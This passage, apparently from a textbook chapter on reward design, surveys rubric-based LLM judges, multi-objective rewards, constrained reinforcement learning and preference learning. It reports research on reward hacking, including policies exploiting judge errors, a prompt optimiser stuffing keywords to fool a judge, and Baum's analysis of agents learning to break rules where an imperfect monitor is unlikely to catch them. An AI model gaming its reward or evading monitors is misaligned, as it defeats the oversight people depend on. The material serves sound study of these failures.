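Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the errors of ordinary judges in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and had three leading models recheck the results. Before training, about 10% of GPT-4o-mini's medical judgements were false passes. Early in training, all three models rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini judged the policy to have newly met, and by the end they rejected 65%. With the stronger judge, the share stayed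 between 15% and 21%.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited a point that the answer never stated, or accepted something merely related to what the rubric required.

Training with a stronger judge did not make up for flaws in the rubrics. The three models compared answers from before and after this training. They rated the trained model's answer better on 85.8% of prompts when given the medical rubrics, but rated the untrained model's answer better on 78.4% without them. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The preference for the untrained model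 comes from other model judges, not people, and its link to the rubrics' weights is only a correlation.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step, so that the policy cannot tailor its answers to a fixed list. This reduced reward hacking in models with up to 8 billion parameters without lowering their scores on the training domain. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training.

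Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training. They have the policy answer with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely the same answers would be without the rubric. This gap narrows while the policy is learning to meet the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing at about the point where the three models' scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. But the measure takes the rubric as correct, so it can't detect anything missing from the rubric.

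### What a person still has to specify

Somebody would have to write the hospital robot's rubric or supply examples from which a model could write one. "Reaches the right ward" is an obvious criterion, but the rubric also has to list what the robot must not do, such as block a trolley or startle a patient.

The judge's instructions have to specify what evidence to use and what to do when that evidence is missing. The company might give the judge readings from force sensors as well as video, but someone first has to realise that force matters.

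Finally, people have to test the judge on enough varied cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 software projects used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. An automatic optimiser then rewrote a model's prompt, without training the model, and filled the model's explanations with keywords the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%.

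The company would also have to repeat the test during training, because a judge that is accurate early on may become much less accurate as training fits the model's behaviour to the judge's mistakes. Repeating the test still takes far fewer human judgements than having people supply every reward. But for expert work like the GDPval tasks, each judgement would still be slow and expensive.

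## What changes when several objectives share one reward?

A rubric that gives 1 point for an essential criterion and 0.3 for an optional one combines several goals into a single number. Any reward for the hospital robot has to do the same, because the hospital wants fast deliveries, clear corridors and calm patients. A designer who scores these goals separately has a vector reward, a list of numbers for each step instead of one. Scalarisation turns the list into a single number, most often by a weighted sum:

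$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_k r_k$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for objective $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The weights usually add up to 1. A return is a sum of rewards, so a policy's return under the combined reward is the same weighted sum of its returns on the separate objectives.

Some policies can be compared without weighting the objectives. If one policy does better than another on one objective and at least as well on the rest, it is the better choice. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy beats in this way, so each can improve on one objective only by doing worse on another. Choosing among them requires a judgement about which objectives matter more.

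With standard algorithms, changing how a reward weighs its objectives means retraining the agent. *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Friedman and Fontaine, 2018) gives the example of a navigation agent whose reward weighs travel time, cost and environmental damage. A commuter who cares about time on Monday and money on Tuesday would have to retrain it.

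### Trade-offs that no weights select

Suppose the hospital has two wings, and the robot can follow one of three policies:

| Policy | Parcels to the north wing per shift | Parcels to the south wing per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the north | 10 | 0 |
| Stay in the south | 0 | 10 |
| Serve both | 4 | 4 |

Suppose a delivery robot can serve the north wing of a building, the south wing, or both. If it serves one wing, it delivers 10 parcels there and none in the other. If it serves both, it delivers only 4 in each because it loses time crossing between them. With a weight of $w$ on the north wing and $1-w$ on the south, the three policies score $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so no choice of $w$ makes serving both wings the best policy. Yet serving both is on the Pareto front of these three policies, since neither of the others does at least as well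 in both wings.

Rejecting the policy that delivers 4 parcels to each wing, as the weighted sum does, may still be the right choice. If the robot tosses a coin before each shift to decide which wing to stay in, each wing gets an average of 5 parcels a shift. The rejection therefore matters only if every shift has to be balanced or the robot must follow a deterministic policy. The coin toss would be fine for office post but not for medicines, because one wing would get nothing on any given day.

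Even when only averages matter, the weights may not produce the intended balance. With equal weights, staying north, staying south and every mixture of the two score 5, so training could end with any of them. With a weight of 0.51 on the north wing, staying north scores highest, and with 0.49, staying south does. A designer who adjusts the weights to get an even split will see the robot switch from one wing to the other.

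### When does a single reward exist?

Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this limit for any rule that ranks policies by their average returns on several objectives. If no weighted sum of the objectives' rewards ranks all the policies the way the rule does, then no Markov reward does either.

A rough argument starts with a policy's return, which under a Markov reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. Two policies that tie on every objective must also tie under the combined reward, because the rule depends only on the objectives. So any change in these visit counts that leaves the return on every objective unchanged must also leave the combined return unchanged. By linear algebra, the combined return must then be a weighted sum of the returns on the objectives, plus a constant.

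The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in 1955 about groups of people. Suppose that each member of a group, and the group as a whole, has a utility for every outcome. Harsanyi showed that if the group finds two gambles equally good on average whenever every member does, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In Skalse and Abate's theorem, the objectives take the place of the people. Their version needed a separate proof because Harsanyi assumed a finite set of outcomes and considered every possible gamble over them, whereas a learner may face infinitely many histories and its policies can produce only some of the gambles.

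The theorem rules out several common ways of balancing goals:

- Lexicographic: compare policies on safety first, and on deliveries only if they tie.
- Worst-case: rank policies by whichever objective they do worst on.
- Threshold-counting: rank policies by how many targets they meet.
- Constrained: maximise deliveries among the policies that are safe enough.

The exceptions are cases where the rule hardly matters, such as a worst-case rule when the same objective always comes out lowest.

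Skalse and Abate explain the worst-case rule with a learner that can repeatedly choose between two kinds of reward. Its best choice may depend on how much of each it has already collected. A robot that spent the morning in the north wing should go south in the afternoon, but a Markov reward for a delivery is the same whatever happened in the morning. The company can avoid this problem by adding the day's tally to the state and rewarding the robot, at the end of each shift, for the smaller of the two totals. The policies in the table then earn 0, 0 and 4. The coin toss also earns 0, so this reward produces the balance within each shift that no choice of weights could produce.

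The theorem is also about ranking every policy correctly, but a company that wants the most deliveries within a safety limit needs only one good policy. Some penalty for unsafe driving may produce that policy, though the company still has to find the right penalty.

### Searching for the weights

Suppose a designer tries every combination of weights in steps of one tenth. Sharing ten tenths among $k$ objectives can be done in $\binom{k+9}{k-1}$ ways, and each may need its own training run:

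| Objectives | Settings | Settings that give every objective some weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 9 |
| 3 | 66 | 36 |
| 5 | 1,001 | 126 |
| 8 | 19,448 | 36 |

At one day per run, 19,448 runs would take a single machine 53 years. The grid is also too coarse for eight objectives, since only 36 of the settings include all eight (last column). With steps of one twentieth, 50,388 settings would include all eight.

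Few designers would search the whole grid, because they can use each result to choose the next setting and many settings lead to the same policy. In the two-wing example, the 11 settings produce only two clear winners and one tie. Slightly wrong weights may also do no harm. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, only one of the four proxies with a wrong weight failed as networks grew. The table therefore shows the work required for an exhaustive search, and a sensible search requires much less.

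A more efficient search doesn't help a designer who can't tell which result is best. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) write in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* that system owners often have no clear picture of what they want to optimise. Once an agent has learned to improve one metric, people often discover others they need to maintain or improve. Much of the work of deploying reinforcement learning therefore goes into deciding how to trade objectives off. The researchers, who worked at Google and DeepMind, are reporting experience rather than a measurement. Discovering objectives late makes it hard to plan ahead, because the table implies that a team that starts with three objectives and discovers two more has 15 times as many settings to consider.

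Plotting the Pareto front can help people choose, though Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that this doesn't work well beyond two or three objectives. They recommend reporting each objective separately when evaluating a policy, and doing so for each group of users. To illustrate the trade-off, they trained two algorithms on four simulated control tasks with the reward

$$r = (1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,r_{\text{safety}}$$

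where $r_{\text{safety}}$ counts the safety constraints that the learner satisfies at each step. As $\alpha$ rose, the learners soon took the constraints into account, but too much weight on safety quickly made them worse at the task.

A term with a small weight can also do harm if it rewards a means to an end, like the checkpoint that the campus robot could circle forever. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that in some environments even a slight reward for a means leads to severe misalignment.

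### Objectives left out of the reward

A designer can also leave an objective out, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies when this does serious harm. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, but the reward covers only some of them.

In one example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four quantities. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the quantities can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

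Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. Optimising the reward could then go like this:

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, raising the proxy reward also raises the true value, because the system starts out putting too little into revenue and engagement. After the second row, each further gain in the proxy reward lowers the true value. The final step raises the proxy reward by 1% and lowers the true value by 12%. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own version of the example, the system eventually does worse than at the start, whichever two attributes the designers reward.

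In this example, the loss stops once diversity and well-being reach zero. The paper's main theorem concerns attributes that can fall much further. Under two conditions, optimising any incomplete reward eventually pushes the true value below any given level. The first is, loosely, that a big enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. This is typically so when each further increase in an attribute brings less benefit or takes more resources. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can become bad enough. A better optimiser doesn't help, because the result holds however the maximum is reached.

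The theorem assumes that the optimisation runs to completion on a fixed reward. If the designers can change the reward along the way, they can do better. At each stage they should reward the attributes that currently add the most value for the resources they use. In the first row of the table, these are revenue and engagement, where a little more attention adds seven times as much value as it would for diversity. In the second row all four are equal, and the designers should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure improves the true value at every stage, but only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and sacrifices omitted attributes only when doing so serves the rewarded ones. Without that last assumption, the only safe choice is to switch the system off at once.

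Another remedy is to prevent the system from affecting anything that the reward leaves out, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. However, the designers would have to protect many attributes without knowing what they are. Changing the reward has a similar weakness, because somebody has to notice that well-being is falling. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe owners who discover new metrics after training, which suggests that people notice some omissions, though often late.

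### Objectives that are hard to measure

Economists met this problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask principal–agent analyses*, discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure, and argued for a fixed salary instead. The paper shows that the critics can be right even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly well.

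Its central example is a builder who is renovating a house. The builder divides their attention between things that nobody can measure, such as courtesy and care over details, and finishing on time, which the owner can measure. The contract pays

$$S = \alpha x + \beta$$

where $x$ is the measured performance, $\alpha$ the size of the bonus and $\beta$ a fixed wage. An hour costs the builder the same effort whichever way they spend it. With any bonus at all, the builder therefore earns more by moving attention from details to speed, and ends up giving the details none. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done with no care at all is worth nothing to the owner. The best contract of this form then has $\alpha = 0$. Since people don't mind doing some work, a builder on a fixed wage is willing to divide their attention as the owner asks.

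The assumption that careless work is worthless is extreme, but the paper also has a more general result. The harder it is to measure one activity, the weaker the incentives should be for other activities that compete with it for time.

A designer of rewards can't copy the fixed wage, because a learner that gets the same reward for everything learns nothing. The closest equivalent is probably to start from a policy that already behaves well and optimise the measured objective only lightly. Stopping early and penalising distance from the original model, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, both do this. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. This carries over more easily. The delivery company could train one system hard on navigation and use a different one, with much lighter training, to talk to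 patients.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the 1991 result to AI training and argues that the structure of the performance measure is unusually transparent there. A designer can read the reward function and see which objectives it leaves out or measures badly, whereas an employer often has to guess what a bonus will encourage.

Safety rules are often the objective that is measured badly. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses training that rewards an agent for completing tasks and penalises it when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. If breaking a rule still increases the average reward after penalties, training favours breaking it, and further training can make the agent better at evading the monitor. Suppose the robot gains 1 point by taking a short cut through a closed ward and loses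 10 if it is caught. If the monitor catches 20% of violations, the average penalty is 2, so the robot scores higher by staying out. If the robot finds a route where the monitor catches only 5%, the average penalty falls to 0.5, and it scores higher by taking the short cut. A penalty weight that was large enough at the start of training can therefore be too small by the end.

### Adding rewards before comparing them

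Language models often train on several rewards at once, such as rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a short enough response. The usual practice is to add these up and then apply GRPO to the totals. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding the rewards first loses information.

Suppose the model writes two answers to a question and can earn two rewards, each 0 or 1. If the first answer earns neither and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. The second case should give a stronger signal, but the standard deviation by which GRPO divides is also twice as large (1.41 instead of 0.71), which cancels the difference. GDPO, the researchers' alternative, computes a separate advantage for each reward and then adds the advantages:

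| Totals for the two answers | Advantages if rewards are added first | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |

A final step rescales the results across the whole batch of questions, so that extra rewards don't make the updates larger.

GDPO doesn't resolve direct conflicts between objectives. Suppose the rewards have equal weights, and one answer is correct but badly formatted while the other is wrong but well formatted. Their advantages cancel, and the model learns nothing from the pair. The advantages also cancel exactly when two of three answers earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, although Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO keeps a signal in that case. Only unequal weights can prevent this cancellation, so the designer still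 has to decide which objective matters more.

GDPO brought modest gains in practice. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, rewarding correct calls and the right format. Over five runs, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also distinguishes the first two rows of the table, but the model trained that way never learned the format. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated with newer work, describes the same loss of information, and *APE* (2026) uses GDPO to train a model that improves prompts for image generation.

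#### Weights that have little effect

The same paper also shows something more important for anyone tuning weights, which is that a reward's weight may have to be cut substantially before the model's behavior clearly changes. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text). They wanted correctness to come first, so they lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, but this hardly changed how often the model went over the limit. The model clearly started to write longer answers only when they lowered the weight to 0.25.

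According to Liu and colleagues, this happens because writing less is much easier than solving harder problems. In a similar run with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. The weights alone therefore don't determine what the learner prioritizes, which also depends on how easily it can earn each reward.

Changing the form of the reward worked better. In the new version, an answer earns the length reward only if it is also correct. The results on AIME problems were:

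| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the separate length reward, both methods left the model less accurate than before training. Only GDPO with the conditional reward improved accuracy, and it still removed most of the overlong answers. Lowering the weight on the conditional reward also had a steadier effect on length.

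The conditional reward can express a preference that no weights on the original two rewards can. Suppose that half of one model's answers are correct but too long, and the rest are wrong but short. Half of another model's answers are correct and short, and the rest are wrong and too long. Both models average 0.5 for correctness and 0.5 for length, so they get the same score under any weighted sum. With the conditional reward and equal weights, the first model's total reward averages 0.5 and the second's averages 1. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem, which covers rules that depend only on the average for each objective. The designer has replaced one objective with a new one, as the delivery company did when it paid for the smaller of the day's two totals.

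Even with GDPO, adding a third objective sometimes reduced performance on another. In an experiment on programming problems, the researchers added a reward for code that runs without errors to the rewards for passing tests and for length. On one set of problems, the share of programs with errors fell from 13.2% to 2.5%, while the average share of tests passed barely changed. On another, the share of programs with errors fell from 36.2% to 28.0%, but the average share of tests passed also fell, from 48.4% to 45.1%.

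## Does keeping the objectives separate make specification easier?

A designer can also keep the objectives separate and train on the vector reward. Researchers disagree about whether this helps. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue that maximising a single number is enough to produce intelligence and all its abilities, and that this number "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that a single number restricts what a system can do, hides the trade-offs between objectives and makes unsafe behaviour more likely.

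### Which is the general case?

The best evidence for a single reward comes from Go. Researchers had worked separately on openings, tactics and endgames, with a different objective for each, and had found the parts very hard to combine. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned all these skills, and how to balance them, from wins and losses alone. With a single goal, each skill is worth whatever it adds to the chance of winning. Silver and colleagues therefore treat learning with several objectives as a special case, whose solutions usually don't carry over to other problems.

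Vamplew and colleagues counter that a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so a method that handles lists of any length also handles single rewards, but not the reverse. They add that weighted sums miss some good trade-offs, as with the robot that serves both hospital wings, and that no single number can express a strict order of priority.

Go is a favorable example for the single-reward argument because players agree on what counts as winning. A hospital has no final score that designers could use to work out how many deliveries to give up to keep a patient calm.

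Silver and colleagues also suggest that almost any reward would produce intelligence in a rich enough environment. An agent that earned 1 for every round pebble it collected might learn to understand tides, use vehicles and even build a corporation to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues note that this closely resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up every resource. If intelligence can come from almost any reward, then an agent's intelligence is no evidence that its reward was right. Silver and colleagues could therefore be correct about where intelligence comes from without making rewards easier to specify.

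Vamplew and colleagues argue, without measuring it, that listing several rewards will typically be easier than designing one that captures everything. One of their reasons is that the engineers of a self-driving car are unlikely to be ethicists or lawyers, so the people responsible for trading speed against harm need to see the options. Whether keeping the rewards separate saves work in practice depends on what the designer has to supply in place of the weights that would combine them.

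### Thresholds instead of weights

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces each penalty weight with a limit. The hospital decides how often the robot may block a trolley, instead of how many points to deduct each time it does. Training then looks for the policy with the highest main reward within the limits.

The usual method puts the reward and the limits into one formula, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_{k} \lambda_k \left( J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k \right)$$

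Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the policy's average return on the main reward, $J_{C_k}(\pi)$ is its average on cost $k$, and $d_k$ is the limit on that cost. Each $\lambda_k$, called a multiplier, is a penalty weight that adjusts itself. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Improve the policy on the main reward minus the costs, with each cost multiplied by its current $\lambda_k$.
2. Measure each cost. Raise $\lambda_k$ if the cost is above its limit and lower it if the cost is below, but never to less than zero.

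In Roy's version, the cost is 1 at each step where the learner breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. Its average is the share of time spent breaking the rule, so the designer can state the limit as a percentage. Suppose the limit is 1%, the robot blocks trolleys 5% of the time, and each update changes the multiplier by ten times the excess over the limit. The multiplier then rises by 0.4 per update. If blocking later falls to 0.5%, the multiplier drops by 0.05 per update, and the learner can concentrate on deliveries again.

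Roy tested this on navigation tasks for video-game characters. In a small world called Arena, the character had to reach a goal while following rules such as staying out of lava 99% of the time and looking at a marker 90% of the time. With fixed weights, only two of the 49 training runs with two penalties produced a policy that obeyed the rules and navigated well, and none of the 343 runs with three penalties did.

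With thresholds, the character learned to follow any one rule and still reach the goal. Given five rules at once, it followed them all but stopped trying to reach the goal. Roy fixed this by adding a threshold that required success in 99% of attempts, and letting that threshold's multiplier also raise the weight on the main reward. The character then followed all five rules and reached the goal in training runs of 10 million steps. The 49 runs with fixed weights had used 147 million steps in total.

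Rules that take a long time to learn caused another problem, because their multipliers keep growing. Roy simulated this with an impossible rule, never to touch the ground, and the growing penalty ruined training. Rescaling the weights so they always add up to 1 kept training stable. With these changes, the method also worked in OpenWorld, a much larger map with buildings and uneven ground, where the character followed four rules and reached its goal after up to 50 million steps.

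These experiments are good evidence that thresholds can save work, though the comparison slightly overstates how much. A practitioner would search for fixed weights more efficiently than by trying every point on a grid. Roy also had to go through the familiar cycle of training, watching and rewriting, adding a threshold after noticing that the character was neglecting its goal.

Limits set as percentages can mislead too. If the limit applies to time steps, a robot that hits someone once every 500 steps collides on 0.2% of them and easily meets a 1% limit. For rare but serious events, the designer needs a limit per trip or a much lower percentage.

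Limits on averages also allow the robot to alternate between wings, as it did with the coin toss in the two-wing example. Suppose it should take as many parcels as possible to the north wing and an average of at least 4 per shift to the south. Its best policy is to spend 60% of shifts in the north and 40% in the south, which averages 6 parcels to the north and 4 to the south, while serving both wings every shift averages only 4 to each. A hospital that needs medicines in the south wing every day has to make that a requirement.

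#### Thresholds for language models

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, bring this approach to GRPO. They found a problem related to the one that GDPO addresses. If training adds up the reward and the penalties before normalising, the effective weight of each term becomes

$$\tilde{\lambda}_k = \lambda_k \, \frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_{\text{total}}}$$

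where $\sigma_k$ is that term's standard deviation within the group and $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ is that of the total. If four of eight answers are correct and one breaks a rule, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.33. With equal multipliers, the rule then counts for only two thirds as much as correctness. Raising one multiplier also changes $\sigma_{\text{total}}$, and with it the size of every other term.

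Girgis and colleagues' method, like GDPO, normalises each term before summing. This kept policies closer to their limits while maintaining or improving performance in a grid world, a driving benchmark and a mathematical reasoning task.

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a similar procedure, in which each secondary objective has a target for its average reward and its multiplier rises while the average is below the target. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a system that picks examples to put in a prompt, so that a language model uses an updated fact. The researchers also derive their reward from a Lagrangian, but they fix the multipliers in advance rather than adjusting them automatically, which makes the reward an ordinary weighted sum.

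### Leaving the choice until later

Thresholds still have to be set before training. Multi-policy learning postpones the decision by preparing for many trade-offs at once. One way to do this is to train a single policy that takes the weights as an input:

1. For each training attempt, a program draws a set of weights at random and shows it to the policy along with the state.
2. The policy earns the weighted sum of the separate rewards, using those weights.
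3. After training, the user sets the weights and can change them at any time.

The commuter who cares about time on Monday and money on Tuesday would only have to change a setting. Vamplew and colleagues build a review cycle on this idea. The system learns policies for all the trade-offs, and people choose one, deploy it and later examine the results. If they dislike the trade-off, they switch to another policy without retraining. If the system misjudged the consequences of its actions, it needs more training. If an objective is missing, they may have to change the system itself.

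Policies that take weights as input can still miss balanced solutions, for the same reason a fixed weighted sum does. Roy addressed this when designing drug molecules, which have to do well on several properties at once. The user asks for a ratio between the objectives instead of giving weights. A molecule's reward is the sum of its scores if they are close enough to that ratio, and 0 otherwise. If the hospital asked for equal service in this way, serving both wings would earn 8 and staying in one would earn 0.

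Roy's models covered the possible trade-offs more completely and evenly than models that used weights. But nobody knows in advance which ratios between objectives are achievable, so some training was wasted on impossible ones. To reduce this waste, Roy kept a table of ratios that had proved fruitless, but the table grows exponentially with the number of objectives. People would also struggle to choose from so many policies.

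### Stating which goal yields

People often describe what they want in terms of priorities, such as "be safe, and then be quick". El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, offer a small formal language for such statements. The designer scores each objective from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (complete success) and joins the scores with "and", "or" and "not". The "and" of $n$ scores is a power mean:

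$$M_p(f_1, \dots, f_n) = \left( \frac{f_1^{\,p} + \dots + f_n^{\,p}}{n} \right)^{1/p}$$

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean (for two scores, the square root of their product), and as $p$ falls further it approaches the lowest score. The language uses values of 0 or below, so that a high score on one objective can't make up for failure on another. If 10 parcels count as complete success, a robot that stays in one wing scores 1 for that wing and 0 for the other, which gives an average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0. Serving both wings scores 0.4 by either measure, so it ranks above staying in one wing under "and" but below it under the average.

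The choice of $p$ also sets a minimum score for each objective. If two objectives have a combined score of 0.6, each must score at least 0.2 under the average, 0.36 under the geometric mean and 0.47 at $p = -2$.

To give one objective priority, the designer adds an offset $\delta$ to the other objective's score $f$ and rescales it, replacing $f$ with $(f + \delta)/(1 + \delta)$. Suppose safety and speed both score 0.2, and speed has an offset of 0.5. The geometric mean of safety's score and speed's adjusted score is 0.31. Raising safety to 0.3 would increase the mean to 0.37, but raising speed to 0.3 would increase it only to 0.33. Improving safety helps more than improving speed by the same small amount until safety's score is 0.5 higher than speed's original score.

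El Mabsout and colleagues used this priority language to train a simulated moon lander. They ranked getting near the landing pad first, then exact position, then leg contact and landing, and saving fuel last. The lander reached the target score in 20,000 steps, compared with 36,000 for the fastest rival method. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the original reward gives a point for every step spent upright, and learners without the priority language often collected about 1,000 points by standing still. After 48,000 steps, learners without the language averaged 750, compared with 2,289 for those that used it.

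Some of that gain may not come from the priorities. The new specification for Hopper scored the speed of each limb, so standing still earned almost nothing, and a designer could have made a similar change to an ordinary reward. The method learned faster but reached lower final scores than some rivals.

Designers still have to choose numbers. They must decide what counts as a score of 0.5 for patient safety, and whether safety should stay 0.5 or 0.1 ahead of speed. El Mabsout and colleagues warn that badly designed scores will distort the priorities.

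### When people can't compare two options

Separate rewards might also be learned from people, as single rewards often are. Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs of clips that a person couldn't compare. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) treat these answers as evidence, because someone who can't choose between two trips may have noticed that one is faster and the other safer. Such preferences, like those of the person who thinks justice and mercy cannot be compared, break the completeness condition for a single reward.

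In their set-up, a person can give four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The multi-objective Bradley–Terry model predicts these answers from $\delta$, the list of differences between the two options on each of $d$ objectives. Each answer gets a score:

$$h_{\text{first}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i, \quad h_{\text{second}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i, \quad h_{\text{equal}} = \alpha, \quad h_{\text{incomp}} = \gamma\sqrt{d}\;\text{std}(\delta) + \beta$$

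The probability of an answer is proportional to $e^h$. The standard deviation is large when the differences vary a lot, as they do when one option wins on speed and the other on safety. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ reflect how readily the person calls options equal or incomparable, and $\gamma$ reflects how sensitive they are to conflict. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the model predicts:

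| First option's lead on speed and safety | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 84% | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| 0 and 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| 3 and −3 | 8% | 8% | 21% | 64% |

Fitting such a model is harder than fitting the standard one, whose loss (the penalty for poor predictions) is a convex, or bowl-shaped, function of the difference between two options. When the loss is convex, a search that keeps going downhill ends at the lowest point. A suitable model's most likely answer is a preference when one option is far better on everything, "equal" when the options tie on everything, and "incomparable" when each is far better on something. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no such model has a convex loss for all four answers.

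The reason is roughly that a bowl-shaped loss can't rise and then fall. The loss for the answer "incomparable" should do this as the first trip changes gradually from much faster but more dangerous than the second to much slower but safer. It should be low at both ends, where speed and safety conflict, and higher in the middle, where the trips are equal.

A downhill search may therefore stop in a dip that isn't the lowest point. Drago and colleagues' guarantee for such a stopping point includes an error that doesn't shrink with more data and is larger when people answer "incomparable" more often. They provide a way to find the best fit for two objectives, but leave an efficient method for three as an open problem.

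The designer also has to specify how many objectives there are. Finding the smallest number of objectives that explains a set of comparisons is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether three are enough.

Even a perfect fit may not identify the objectives, because the model's predictions depend only on the sum and standard deviation of the differences between the options. Suppose the objectives are speed, safety and quietness. One option might be 3 better on speed and equal on the others, or 1 worse on speed and 2 better on each of the others. The differences add up to 3 and have the same standard deviation in both cases, so the model predicts identical answers and the answers can't show which case is true. With two objectives, the only ambiguity is which objective is which and how large the conflict between them is. For any number of objectives, the comparisons do determine the sum, which is a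 single reward with equal weights.

This work is theoretical, with an illustration in a grid world, so it doesn't show how real people would use the fourth answer. Drago and colleagues acknowledge that people may also call options incomparable because the question is unclear or information is missing. A system that treated every such answer as a conflict would learn conflicts that don't exist.

### What separation gains

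Even when objectives are kept separate, each can be a poor proxy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for language models, in which developers train a different reward model for each objective on people's comparisons. Each reward model can have all the faults of a single learned reward. For instance, a limit on harmful answers restricts only the answers that the harm model scores as harmful.

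Deploying a single policy also fixes a trade-off between the objectives, whichever method produced the policy. If a robot takes a 30-second detour to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of blocking a trolley, its behaviour implies that a blocked trolley is at least as bad as 30,000 seconds of delay, or more than eight hours. That judgement remains when the objectives are kept separate, though it can be easier to see.

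With thresholds, the final multiplier helps people choose the limit. By a standard result in optimisation, it is roughly how much of the main reward the robot would lose for each unit the limit was tightened. Suppose the main reward is parcels delivered per day and the multiplier on blocked trolleys settles at 500. Tightening the limit from 1% to 0.9% would then reduce deliveries by about half a parcel a day. A hospital manager would not know whether 500 was a good weight, but could easily say whether having fewer blocked trolleys was worth delivering half a parcel less each day.

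Keeping the objectives separate also makes revision easier, but only multi-policy learning avoids retraining, and only for objectives included from the start. If patients complain about noise at night and noise was not one of the objectives, the company has to train again.

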